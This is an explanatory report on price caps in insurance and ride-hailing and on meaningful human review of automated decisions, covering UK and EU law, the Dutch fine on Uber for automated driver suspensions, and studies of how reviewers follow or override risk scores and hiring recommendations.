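To find out which had happened, Chan and colleagues collected records on about a tenth of the customers of 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, from the start of 2019 to March 2024. The firms accounted for about 80% of home premiums and 57% of motor premiums.

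The rule applied to every insurer from the same day, so the economists had no unaffected group for comparison and instead used differences in past behaviour. They grouped policies by underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. They measured past price walking in each group by estimating how much the margin had risen with each extra year a customer stayed. Then they checked whether average prices changed differently after the reforms in the groups with more price walking. If prices rose by £50 in a group with no price walking and by £40 in a group with a lot of it, they would attribute a £10 reduction in the second group to the reforms.

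This method, a continuous form of difference-in-differences, assumes that prices in all the groups would have moved in parallel without the reforms. Chan and colleagues found strong evidence that prices did so before 2022, but that can't prove that the inflation of 2022 and 2023 affected all the groups equally. The method would also miss any price change that the reforms caused equally in every group, for example by strengthening competition across the whole market.

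In home insurance, existing customers had paid an average of £95.38 more than new ones, and afterwards they paid £49.17 more. Almost all of the narrowing came from higher prices for new customers, whose average rose by £45.72, from £176.64 to £222.36, while existing customers' average fell by only 49p. Existing customers did gain something, since their prices stayed level while inflation was high and insurers' expected claims costs were rising sharply.

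In motor insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers grew after the reforms, and the FCA counts that as a success. New customers had paid an average of £20.76 more than existing ones, and this rose to £109.19. Existing customers are cheaper to insure on average, so when prices were similar, insurers earned a much higher margin on them. After the reforms, margins rose much less with each year a customer stayed. They were still somewhat higher for long-standing customers, but most firms could explain this without any breach of the rule. Most breaches that supervisors found were technical errors, such as a system failing to use a customer's updated details.

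The estimated saving of £6.63 per motor policy (plausible range £0.68 to £12.59) is about 1.3% of the average premium after the reforms. Over ten years, the estimated saving is about £1.6 billion (range £163 million to £3.0 billion). The FCA had forecast savings of £2.5 billion for motor insurance and £1.7 billion for home insurance, but it could not detect any effect on average home insurance prices. Insurers that volunteered figures reported higher running costs than forecast, averaging £1.2 million instead of £0.7 million at large firms, although the firms with the highest costs may have been the most likely to reply.

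A worse policy can cancel out the saving from a lower premium. Chan and colleagues found that average claims payouts stayed stable and that limits on home cover rose for most customers. They found no sign in their sample that insurers had removed features such as legal cover or windscreen repair. But insurers raised the compulsory excess on motor policies, the part of a claim that the customer has to pay. The rule on renewal prices does not cap this excess. If an insurer raised it by £50, a driver who claimed would lose more than seven years' worth of the average saving. The study did not establish that the reforms caused the increase, and its findings on overall quality were inconclusive.

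Insurers may also have found ways around the rule. One is brand cycling, in which a company attracts customers to a new brand with low prices, then raises prices for everyone on it. The brand stops winning business, but by then the company has launched another cheap one. New and renewing customers of each brand pay the same, so the rule does not prevent this. Another is to sell new customers a basic "bronze" policy and keep existing customers on a more expensive one renamed "silver" or "gold". The price comparison site Go.Compare reported that the number of basic "essentials" car policies had almost tripled since the reforms. The increase might be avoidance or a response to households having less money to spend. A quarter of the firms in the FCA's sample sold no such policies, so the sample may understate the shift.

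The most serious objection is that the rule may have helped the wrong people. Before 2022 a driver on a tight budget could switch every year and collect the introductory discounts that loyal customers were paying for. In an earlier market study, the FCA had warned that regular switchers could end up worse off. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the winners may include wealthy people who never bothered to shop around, and that the losers may include financially vulnerable people who depended on the cheap deals. They could not tell whether this happened, because their data cover policies and not the people who hold them. They work for the FCA and were judging their employer's reforms, though they sought an academic peer review and published their null result for home insurance. In the rule's defence, the old discounts were partly paid for by people who showed signs of vulnerability, according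 to the FCA's research. That is a good argument for ending price walking, but it does not show whether poorer customers gained overall.

### Emergency caps on ride-hailing fares

Uber and similar apps automatically raise fares when ride requests exceed the supply of drivers, which is known as surge pricing. In July 2014 Uber agreed with New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, to cap these fares during emergencies. The cap is the highest price charged in the previous 60 days, excluding the three days with the highest surge prices. If fares on the four most expensive days peaked at 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5 times the normal rate, the cap is 2.5 times the normal rate. A city that has recently had several busy weekends therefore gets a higher cap than a quiet one.

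This kind of cap works only after somebody has recognised the emergency. When a gunman took hostages in a Sydney café in December 2014, Uber's fares rose to several times the normal level as people tried to leave the area. After a public outcry the same day, the company made rides out of the city centre free and promised refunds. On the night of the London Bridge attack in June 2017, Uber suspended surge pricing, first near the bridge and then across the centre, but some passengers had already seen higher fares. An automatic upper limit on every fare would have applied from the start of both emergencies, but it would also have restricted fares during ordinary busy periods such as Saturday nights.

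The case against such a limit is that it can leave people without a ride. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, 2015) compared two busy nights in New York. After a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden, surge pricing worked normally, more drivers came to the area and waiting times barely changed. On New Year's Eve, a fault switched surge pricing off for 26 minutes. Waiting times rose sharply, and fewer than a quarter of requests ended in a ride. But two of the authors worked for Uber, and New Year's Eve differs from a concert in many ways. Removing surge pricing is also far more drastic than capping it at two or three times the normal fare.

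Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017) explain in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* why a shortage of drivers can make itself worse. When fares are too low for the demand, nearly every driver is busy and the nearest free one may be far away. If a typical ride takes 16 minutes, a driver who needs four minutes to reach each passenger can complete three rides an hour. If the pick-up takes 14 minutes, the same driver can complete only two. The low fare has then cut the number of rides by a third, even though the number of drivers is the same.

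Uber's response in Sydney suggests a way to protect passengers without losing drivers. It charged passengers nothing for rides out of the centre but kept paying drivers the higher rate to come in. The company has to cover the difference, which is affordable for a few hours in one district but would be very expensive as a permanent policy. Some caps are permanent. In July 2025 India's transport ministry issued guidelines that let ride-hailing companies charge up to twice the base fare at busy times, up from 1.5 times, and require them to charge at least half the base fare at quiet times.

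### What separates the caps that protected customers

| Limit | Who set it | What it held back | What could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate's plan for Maryland | The insurer | Nearly all of every cut, and most of the rise for customers on cheaper policies | Premiums of customers already paying the most, by up to 20% |
| RealPage's guardrails, as alleged | The software company | Falls in recommended rents | Most rises in recommended rents |
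| Britain's renewal rule | The regulator | Renewal prices above the new-customer price | New customers' prices, the excess and the choice of brands |
| Uber's emergency cap in New York | The attorney general, by agreement with Uber | Fares above a recent high | Waiting times |

The companies that designed their own limits restricted price cuts more tightly than price rises, probably because limiting cuts protects the seller's income and firms can truthfully describe either limit as stability. Public authorities set the two limits that worked in the customer's favour. But a cap set outside the company isn't always good, as Michigan's trouble with territorial rates showed, and a company's own cap may help some people. Allstate's plan would have spared over 42,000 customers a steep rise, while withholding cuts from an even larger number.

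The easiest thing to check about a cap is which direction of price change it limits. A reviewer can take a customer whose raw output is well below the current price and calculate how long the firm would take to pass on the reduction. For one man in Maryland, it would have taken more than a century. Under the hard floor, a tenant whose rent was already the lowest in the area might never have received a reduction.

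Choosing which quantity to cap is harder, because a firm can comply with a limit on one number by changing another. The British rule limits the difference between two prices, and home insurers closed much of that difference by raising the lower price. Allstate's limits applied to the change from the previous year's premium, so they would have preserved existing overcharges and bargains. A cap on the margin over expected costs would have limited overcharges directly in both cases, but a regulator would have to check the insurer's cost estimates. Several firms in the FCA's sample changed how they calculated expected claims during the period studied.

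## Giving human reviewers real power over a decision

A reviewer with the power to reverse decisions can help someone whose account a fraud model has wrongly frozen, which a cap cannot do. Many firms formally give a reviewer this power. Lawmakers have had to decide what kind of human review exempts a decision from the rules on automated decisions, because otherwise a firm could avoid those rules by paying someone to approve the model's decisions without examining them.

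### What the law counts as human involvement

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

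Rules that cover only decisions made "solely" by automated means give firms a reason to add a token employee. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, then Britain's data-protection regulator, summarised the British and European guidance on human review. Reviewers must weigh up the system's recommendation, must not routinely apply it, and need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

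In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A model's output can therefore be the regulated decision, even if an employee at another company signs the refusal.

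Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new system has been in force since 5 February 2026, though tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For such decisions, the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject* requires the firm to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

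The ICO's draft guidance from March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, explains what makes human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) "meaningful". The reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also consider the data behind the decision and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. These conditions apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. By that reasoning, an insurer's choice of a 50% cap on renewal increases is not meaningful human involvement in any customer's price.

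The guidance may still change. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026 and a statutory code after that. The regulator has been called the Information Commission since 30 September, but *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) confirms that its powers are the same.

The EU's AI Act regulates both the design and the use of AI systems. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers of "high-risk" systems to build them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people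 with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Those uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

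Article 14 does not require a person to review each decision, except for some biometric identification. It is also unclear how a regulator would establish that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for "effective" oversight as a remaining challenge and expects testing to be complex.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, define human involvement much as the British guidance does. A person must know how to interpret the output, review it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. In September 2026 the state's governor signed SB 947, which deals with employers' use of automated systems in decisions about workers.

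### Information, competence, authority and time

The laws differ in scope, but a firm could use the same four tests to prepare for all of them.

| Test | What the reviewer needs | How a firm can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The facts of the case, ideally including some that the model did not use | The screen shows a score and nothing else |
| Competence | Training in what the model measures and where it tends to go wrong | The reviewer cannot tell a likely error from a sound result |
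| Authority | The power to change the decision without suffering for it | Managers count overrides as mistakes |
| Time | Enough minutes to read the file before the decision takes effect | The workload leaves a few seconds for each case |

None of these laws sets a minimum review time, so time is the easiest test to neglect. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, an employer's software rates each job candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can read every candidate's answers, is free to choose among the candidates, and has been trained to review all the scores. But the manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator concluded that the rejections of the red candidates were solely automated.

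Most of the employers that the ICO spoke to thought their software merely supported human decisions, but the evidence often suggested that hiring managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates at all. These candidates most need a human reviewer, because any good candidate the software has underrated will be among those rated red or amber. Managers review the green-rated candidates carefully, but a mistaken green rating usually causes nothing worse than a wasted interview.

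A reviewer who has only the model's inputs can do little more than repeat its calculation. In the ICO's example of adequate review, the recruiter reads every candidate's answers and scores and can also consult other material, such as CVs. A loan officer might learn from a phone call that an applicant missed payments last year after a stay in hospital.

A reviewer's authority depends on how managers treat the people who use it. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) summarises advice that reviewers should know how often the system is wrong and should not be penalised for overriding it. A bonus for cases closed per hour penalises overrides if they take longer than approvals. McClune (2026) complains in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* that workplaces penalise the very person the AI Act requires, and that nobody has explained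 how to provide or enforce the necessary authority.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority announced a €824,990,000 fine against Uber for suspending drivers by computer. It is the second-largest GDPR fine yet, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The CNIL passed the case to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data outside the EU.

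The latest decision concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, such as drivers taking needless detours that raised the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. If it flagged possible fraud, it suspended the driver's account. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the Dutch authority, removed some of them permanently when the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber as soon as the account closed. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of European data-protection regulators, adds that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions and has since stopped the violations.

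Uber disputes part of this, according to Sterling's Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that its policies included human review and a chance for drivers to object. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

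The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out every driver suspended for suspected fraud. Reviewing all 126 cases, which came from a whole continent, would have taken one person 21 hours at ten minutes each, or about 250 hours at two hours each. That weakens any excuse based on cost. Suspected fraud is harder to handle because there are probably many more cases and a delay lets dishonest drivers carry on. But Uber could still have compensated honest drivers for their losses once a reviewer had cleared their accounts.

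The Dutch regulator fined Uber for having no human review. The CNIL attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention", and Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, likewise explains that the GDPR allows a company to score drivers and to deactivate them, but not to let software do both alone in these circumstances. The case therefore does not settle how good a review must be. If an Uber employee had approved each suspension after a two-second look, the regulator would have had to decide whether that was real involvement. The British draft guidance suggests that it would not be, but that guidance does not bind the Dutch authority, and the appeal may depend on Uber's claim that people were already involved.

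### Which decisions a person should review

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every case would take about 1,667 hours a day, or about 238 reviewers if each can do seven hours of careful reading. If the lender flags only 5% of cases for review, it needs about 12 reviewers, but they will miss every harmful decision that wasn't flagged. The lender could also spread those 12 people over all 10,000 cases and claim that a human sees everything, but each case would get only about 30 seconds.

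To compare the options, suppose also that the model refuses 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants and that 200 of the refusals are wrong. The flag picks out the 500 refusals closest to the pass mark, which include 120 of the wrong ones. Of the 200 wrongly refused applicants, 40 appeal, and so do 60 of the other 800.

| Which cases a person reviews | Cases a day | Reviewer-hours a day | Wrong refusals that reach a reviewer |
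|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 10,000 | 1,667 | 200 |
| Every refusal | 1,000 | 167 | 200 |
| Flagged refusals | 500 | 83 | 120 |
| Appeals | 100 | 17 | 40 |

The last column gives the most that reviewers could correct, since they also overlook some of the errors in front of them.

Reviewing every decision, rather than only refusals, also covers wrong approvals, such as a loan that the borrower cannot afford, but the lender must pay for 1,500 extra hours a day. It makes sense where decisions are few and serious, as with Uber's 126 deactivations, or where a favourable answer can do as much damage as an unfavourable one. For most high-volume lending, reviewing only the refusals seems a better use of the money.

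A flag saves more time, but its value depends on what triggers it. Many firms would flag the cases where the model is least certain. This catches borderline applicants but misses confident mistakes, such as when the lender has mixed up two people with the same name, one of whom has gone bankrupt. In the example, 80 people a day are wrongly refused without any employee seeing their case. If the flag picked half the refusals at random, it would catch only half the errors, and that number would rise to 100. A firm can add other triggers, such as a recent change of address or a refusal that contradicts years of good payments. It can also send reviewers a small random sample of the unflagged cases. Reviewing fifty a day would take just over eight hours. Under the British guidance, spot checks do not count as human involvement in the cases nobody checked, but the firm can use the sample to learn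 what its flag is missing.

Flagging also tends to fail when it is most needed. If a data fault makes the system flag 2,000 cases in one day, the 12 reviewers have two and a half minutes for each. The firm should decide in advance what happens to the cases they cannot reach. If the model's refusals take effect automatically when the queue is full, a serious fault will let refusals through without review. Holding the decisions is safer for the applicants, though they have to wait.

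Appeals take the least reviewer time, and they can be more informative than routine reviews because the applicant can supply facts that the model did not have. In the example, reviewers spend 25 minutes per wrong refusal that reaches them through appeals, compared with 50 minutes per wrong refusal if they read every refusal. But four out of five wrongly refused people never appeal. Some do not know that they can, and others need the money quickly and go to a more expensive lender. The harm has also usually started by the time anyone reviews the case, and an apology does not compensate a suspended driver for fares lost during the appeal.

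Which decisions people review also has legal consequences. The ICO's draft gives the example of a bank whose software decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a person reviews the result only if the customer challenges it. The ICO considers that this decision lacks meaningful human involvement. The British rules now generally allow such a system if the bank provides the safeguards, which include human intervention for anyone who asks. If a firm reviews only flagged cases, its other decisions are still solely automated, so it can't treat all its customers as having had a human decision.

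The need for speed sometimes justifies acting before a human reviews the decision. A bank that sees an account being emptied may want to freeze it within seconds. It can do so automatically, have someone review the case within the hour, and accept that the law treats the freeze as automated. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, a technology body for London councils, and the law firm Shoosmiths, calls for review that is "timely" as well as meaningful and competent. A customer with a frozen account is better served by an adequate review the same day than by an excellent one a month later.

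### Deciding before or after seeing the output

A firm can show reviewers the model's recommendation from the start, or have them record their own decision first. Showing it from the start is quicker because reviewers can go straight to the doubtful parts of the file, and it may help them notice something they would have missed when tired. But once reviewers have seen a recommendation to refuse, they can easily read the file as a list of reasons for refusing.

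Recording a decision before seeing the model's answer protects the reviewer's own judgement. If the two answers differ, the reviewer has to choose between them and cannot drift into agreement. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought without the model. The drawback is that the reviewer must do the whole job each time. If comparing the two answers adds two minutes to a ten-minute review, the lender's 1,000 refusals take 200 hours instead of 167. Reviewers may also become attached to their first answer and reject a better one from the model. Experiments on reviewers can measure how strongly people favour the model's answer or their own.

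The firm could have reviewers decide before seeing the model's output only in serious cases and a random tenth of the rest. It could also show reviewers the evidence immediately and hold back only the score. That seems a good compromise when the model extracts useful facts from a long file, because reviewers can use the facts without knowing the model's answer.

A second reviewer is another way to get an independent view. When certain systems identify a person remotely, for example from their face, the AI Act requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and they work independently, both will confirm only 4% (20% of 20%). But if the second reviewer sees the first one's signature and trusts it, the figure could stay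 close to 20%. Requiring two confirmations also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, an independent pair will reject 9.75%.

### Overrides in one direction or both

Some firms let staff change decisions only in the customer's favour. An employee can approve a refused loan or lift a suspension but cannot refuse someone the model approved. This makes it harder for a prejudiced employee to hurt a customer, and the customer risks nothing by asking for a review. A hurried review is also less dangerous, because at worst it leaves the model's decision in place.

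One-way overrides can still be unfair. If staff are generous mainly to people who remind them of themselves, everyone else is left with the model's harsher decision. One-way overrides also cannot correct errors in the other direction. A reviewer who can only approve loans cannot block one to someone who plainly cannot repay. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation", which is hard to reconcile with a one-way power.

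A firm can also abuse human overrides. An insurer that lets front-line staff discount renewal prices could raise every quote by £20 and have staff take £20 off for anyone who complains. Its records would show thousands of overrides, all in the customer's favour, but customers who complained would pay only what they would have paid anyway, and everyone else would pay £20 more.

Two-way overrides suit decisions where an error in either direction can hurt someone. In child protection, for example, an unnecessary investigation can harm a family, and missing a necessary one can harm a child. A firm can still set different rules for each direction. It might let one reviewer reverse a refusal but require a second to agree before reversing an approval. Customers who were wrongly refused then get a quick correction, and no employee can withdraw an approval on their suspicion alone.

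### Who has to give reasons

Firms often require reviewers to give a written reason for overriding a model but not for agreeing with it. Requiring a reason for overrides is reasonable because it makes reviewers think twice before acting on a hunch. The reasons also help the people who maintain the model find faults, as when 40 reviewers in a month write that it handled seasonal income incorrectly.

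Requiring written reasons only for overrides makes it easier for reviewers to agree with the model. Suppose a reviewer has to finish 42 cases in a seven-hour day, at ten minutes each, and a written reason takes another three minutes. Someone who overrides ten decisions falls half an hour behind, the time needed for three cases, while a colleague who agrees with every decision finishes on time. Staff therefore have a reason to approve the model's output, even though nobody at the firm has told them to.

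Requiring reviewers to give reasons only when they agree with the system would encourage them to override it. This might suit a system known to refuse too many people, because reviewers would have to justify each refusal they upheld. As a general policy, it would lead to needless overrides.

Requiring reasons both for agreeing with the model and for overriding it removes the bias, but it takes time. At three minutes each, reasons for all 1,000 daily refusals take 50 hours, and many reviewers will soon be pasting in "agree with assessment". It is better to ask for one specific fact from the file that supports the decision, such as a payslip that does not match the stated income. This takes less time to write than a full explanation and is difficult to supply without opening the file. The British guidance similarly tells organisations to record how the human was involved, whichever way the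 decision went.

### A limited number of overrides

A manager who fears that staff will override the model too freely might limit each person to, say, 20 overrides a month. Even without a formal limit, overrides can be scarce because they use up another resource, such as hospital beds. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how an ideal decision-maker would use a limited number of overrides.

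Their model concerns a caseworker who places homeless households. In each round, two households arrive and there is one place in transitional housing, which is more stable than an emergency shelter. The default rule gives the place to the needier household, but the caseworker can override it if the other household would benefit more. The caseworker has only K overrides for T rounds, so using one now may leave none for a later round.

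The best strategy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. With τ rounds left (counting the present one) and k overrides in hand, the threshold is

threshold = V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

V is the total welfare the caseworker can expect from the remaining rounds. The first term is the expected future welfare if she keeps the override, and the second is the expected future welfare if she uses it.

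Suppose a caseworker has one override to use over two rounds. Half the time, the default is already the best choice and an override would gain nothing. The other half, an override gains 10 points of welfare. An override saved for the last round is then worth 5 points on average, so she should use it at the first opportunity, because 10 is more than 5. Suppose instead that a useful override gains 2 points nine times out of ten and 82 points the tenth time. The average is still 10, and the saved override is still worth 5. But she should now pass up a 2-point gain in the first round, because 2 is less than 5, and save the override in case the last round offers 82. She will override in the first round 5% of the time instead of 50%.

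Pokharel and colleagues call the second kind of distribution fat-tailed, meaning that rare cases have very large gains. They prove that, for a broad class of distributions, the override rate depends on the distribution's shape, not its scale. If every gain were 100 times larger, the threshold would also be 100 times larger and the caseworker would override just as often. A low override rate therefore doesn't show that little is at stake. Intensive care staff might rarely override a recommendation because they are saving their few overrides for a disaster.

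To see whether real caseworkers behave similarly, the researchers used records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there relied on professional judgement and had no algorithm to override. The researchers trained a small decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 facts about each household, and counted any departure from its prediction as an override. Caseworkers sent some households to transitional housing when the tree predicted a shelter, and did the reverse for others.

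Caseworkers seemed to respond to the supply of places. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would override the prediction by downgrading a household to a shelter were 19% lower. The odds of an upgrade were 10% higher, but that result was statistically weak. Overrides were also more common early in the week and early in the financial year, with odds 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Caseworkers may use overrides early because the gains are fairly even. A simpler explanation is that households that waited over the weekend arrive on Monday with more complicated problems. Pokharel and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

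The study is useful for understanding how people might ration overrides, but it gives no reason to limit them. The caseworker in the model always knows exactly how much an override would gain, so she never makes a bad one, and having more overrides can only help. A limit makes sense only if reviewers often make things worse, and the model includes no such reviewers. Its definition of a gain is also debatable, because every override takes a place away from a needier household and gives it to one that will make better use of it. A charity might think caseworkers should not be free to do this.

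A strict limit also causes problems under the legal tests. A reviewer who has used all 20 overrides by the 18th of the month has no authority to change a decision until the next month. Someone whose case arrives on the 19th gets the model's decision, however obvious the mistake, and under the British draft guidance that decision would probably count as solely automated. A softer limit avoids this by letting the reviewer continue after the 20th override, but requiring a colleague to look at each further one before it takes effect. At five minutes each, checking ten extra overrides would take less than an hour a month. The colleague might discover that the reviewer is careless or that the model has started to go wrong.

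## Whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output or replacing a right one. A firm that worries only about the first failure will urge its staff to be more sceptical, which may well cause more of the second. Researchers have often found both. Much of the best evidence comes from American bail courts, where judges are free to ignore the risk score they see, and records later show whether a released defendant returned to court. The rest comes mostly from hiring, university admissions and child protection.

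### Passing on a biased recommendation

People who screen job applicants can adopt the bias of the system that advises them. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this on 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each of 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers excluded any round in which a participant picked him. In the remaining rounds participants picked three of the four qualified candidates, so each set of picks favoured one race by two to one.

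Participants did the first round without help. In the next three they also saw recommendations from a simulated AI system, which were neutral in one round, moderately biased in another and completely biased in a third. The researchers based the moderate bias on how strongly three real language models favoured white candidates when ranking similar CVs. Half the conditions reversed the direction of the bias. These are the results for the well-paid jobs:

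| Advice | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants who chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Complete bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Complete bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

With moderately biased advice, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the system's. They resisted completely biased advice a little, but about nine in ten still followed it (about 85% for low-paid jobs). Hiring experience made no detectable difference, and a low opinion of the system only partly protected people from its bias. For well-paid jobs, people who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to choose mostly white candidates when the system recommended no white candidates.

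Participants in the experiment lost nothing by following the system's advice, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good, and no participant saw enough rounds to notice a pattern. The experiment therefore doesn't show that recruiters will reject a clearly better candidate because a system recommends someone else. But recruiters often have to choose between people who look equally good on paper, and a biased system can do a lot of harm in those choices alone.

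Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Some employers use similar tests in training. People who took the test first chose candidates who defied the stereotype about 13% more often. The University of Washington press release *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) calls this a 13% drop in bias and suggests that companies could use such tests. That seems too optimistic, because although the order of the tasks had some effect overall, none of the separate comparisons in the paper was statistically significant.

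Prison staff in Catalonia agree with their software even more often than the participants in Washington's experiment did. A system called RisCanvi predicts whether an inmate will reoffend, and staff press one button to validate the rating or another to modify it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to figures quoted in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, although only 18% of the inmates it predicts will reoffend actually do.

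Those two figures don't show how many mistakes the staff catch. Suppose the system rates 1,000 inmates and labels 50 of them high-risk, of whom nine go on to reoffend. Staff change 32 of the 1,000 ratings. Those changes could correct 32 of the 41 high-risk ratings that proved wrong, or none of them if staff changed only low-risk ratings. A high-risk label also isn't necessarily a mistake when the inmate doesn't reoffend, since an 18% chance of reoffending may be several times the average. The design of the screen is a better reason for concern, because staff never have to state a judgement of their own, so the machine's rating can anchor theirs.

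### Experts who were hard to sway

Admissions officers at a highly selective American university were much more stubborn. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the university's past decisions and used both to score 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate, but they disagreed on 73% of applicants, and the average gap was about 1.5 points. Officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, next to each application. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of a higher score on an applicant's outcome without scoring anyone with a model they knew to be worse.

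Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The effect did not grow steadily with the size of the disagreement, as it should have if officers were relying on the score. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so even a one-point increase would have improved an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

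Lee and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot tell from their data which is right. The officers may have given the score hardly any weight, or they may have used it while sensibly ignoring small differences. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but the models were predicting the university's usual decisions, so this would have happened even if the officers had never seen the scores. The experiment also does not show that officers catch errors. There is no correct list of students to admit, and a reviewer who ignores every score disregards accurate scores as well as mistaken ones.

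Judges have been similarly hard to influence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on risk scores in criminal courts, including the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those in cases where they saw no score. In Virginia, which gives judges a score at sentencing, the score's influence declined over the years. The review finds no sign in this research that judges rely too much on the scores. However, most of the research covers a few American tools, and judges have far more independence than claims handlers.

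### Overruling a better prediction

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges more often show good or bad judgement when they ignore a risk score. It covers 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with one score for the risk that the defendant would miss court and another for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm used these scores to recommend release or detention. The report also included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness.

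The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and they released 54% of those it would have detained.

The economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because simply counting misconduct among released defendants would be unfair to lenient judges, who take more chances. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. If the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have produced only 14 such cases, or 17.5%, the judge chose worse than the algorithm. Her leniency doesn't explain the difference, because both release 80 people.

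The judge jailed some of the 80 people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues rely on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and the conduct of those defendants shows how low-scoring defendants behave in general, including those a stricter judge would have jailed. The economists extrapolate from there, and several ways of doing this gave similar answers.

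On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin to decide which recommendations to override. The remaining 10%, roughly six judges, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

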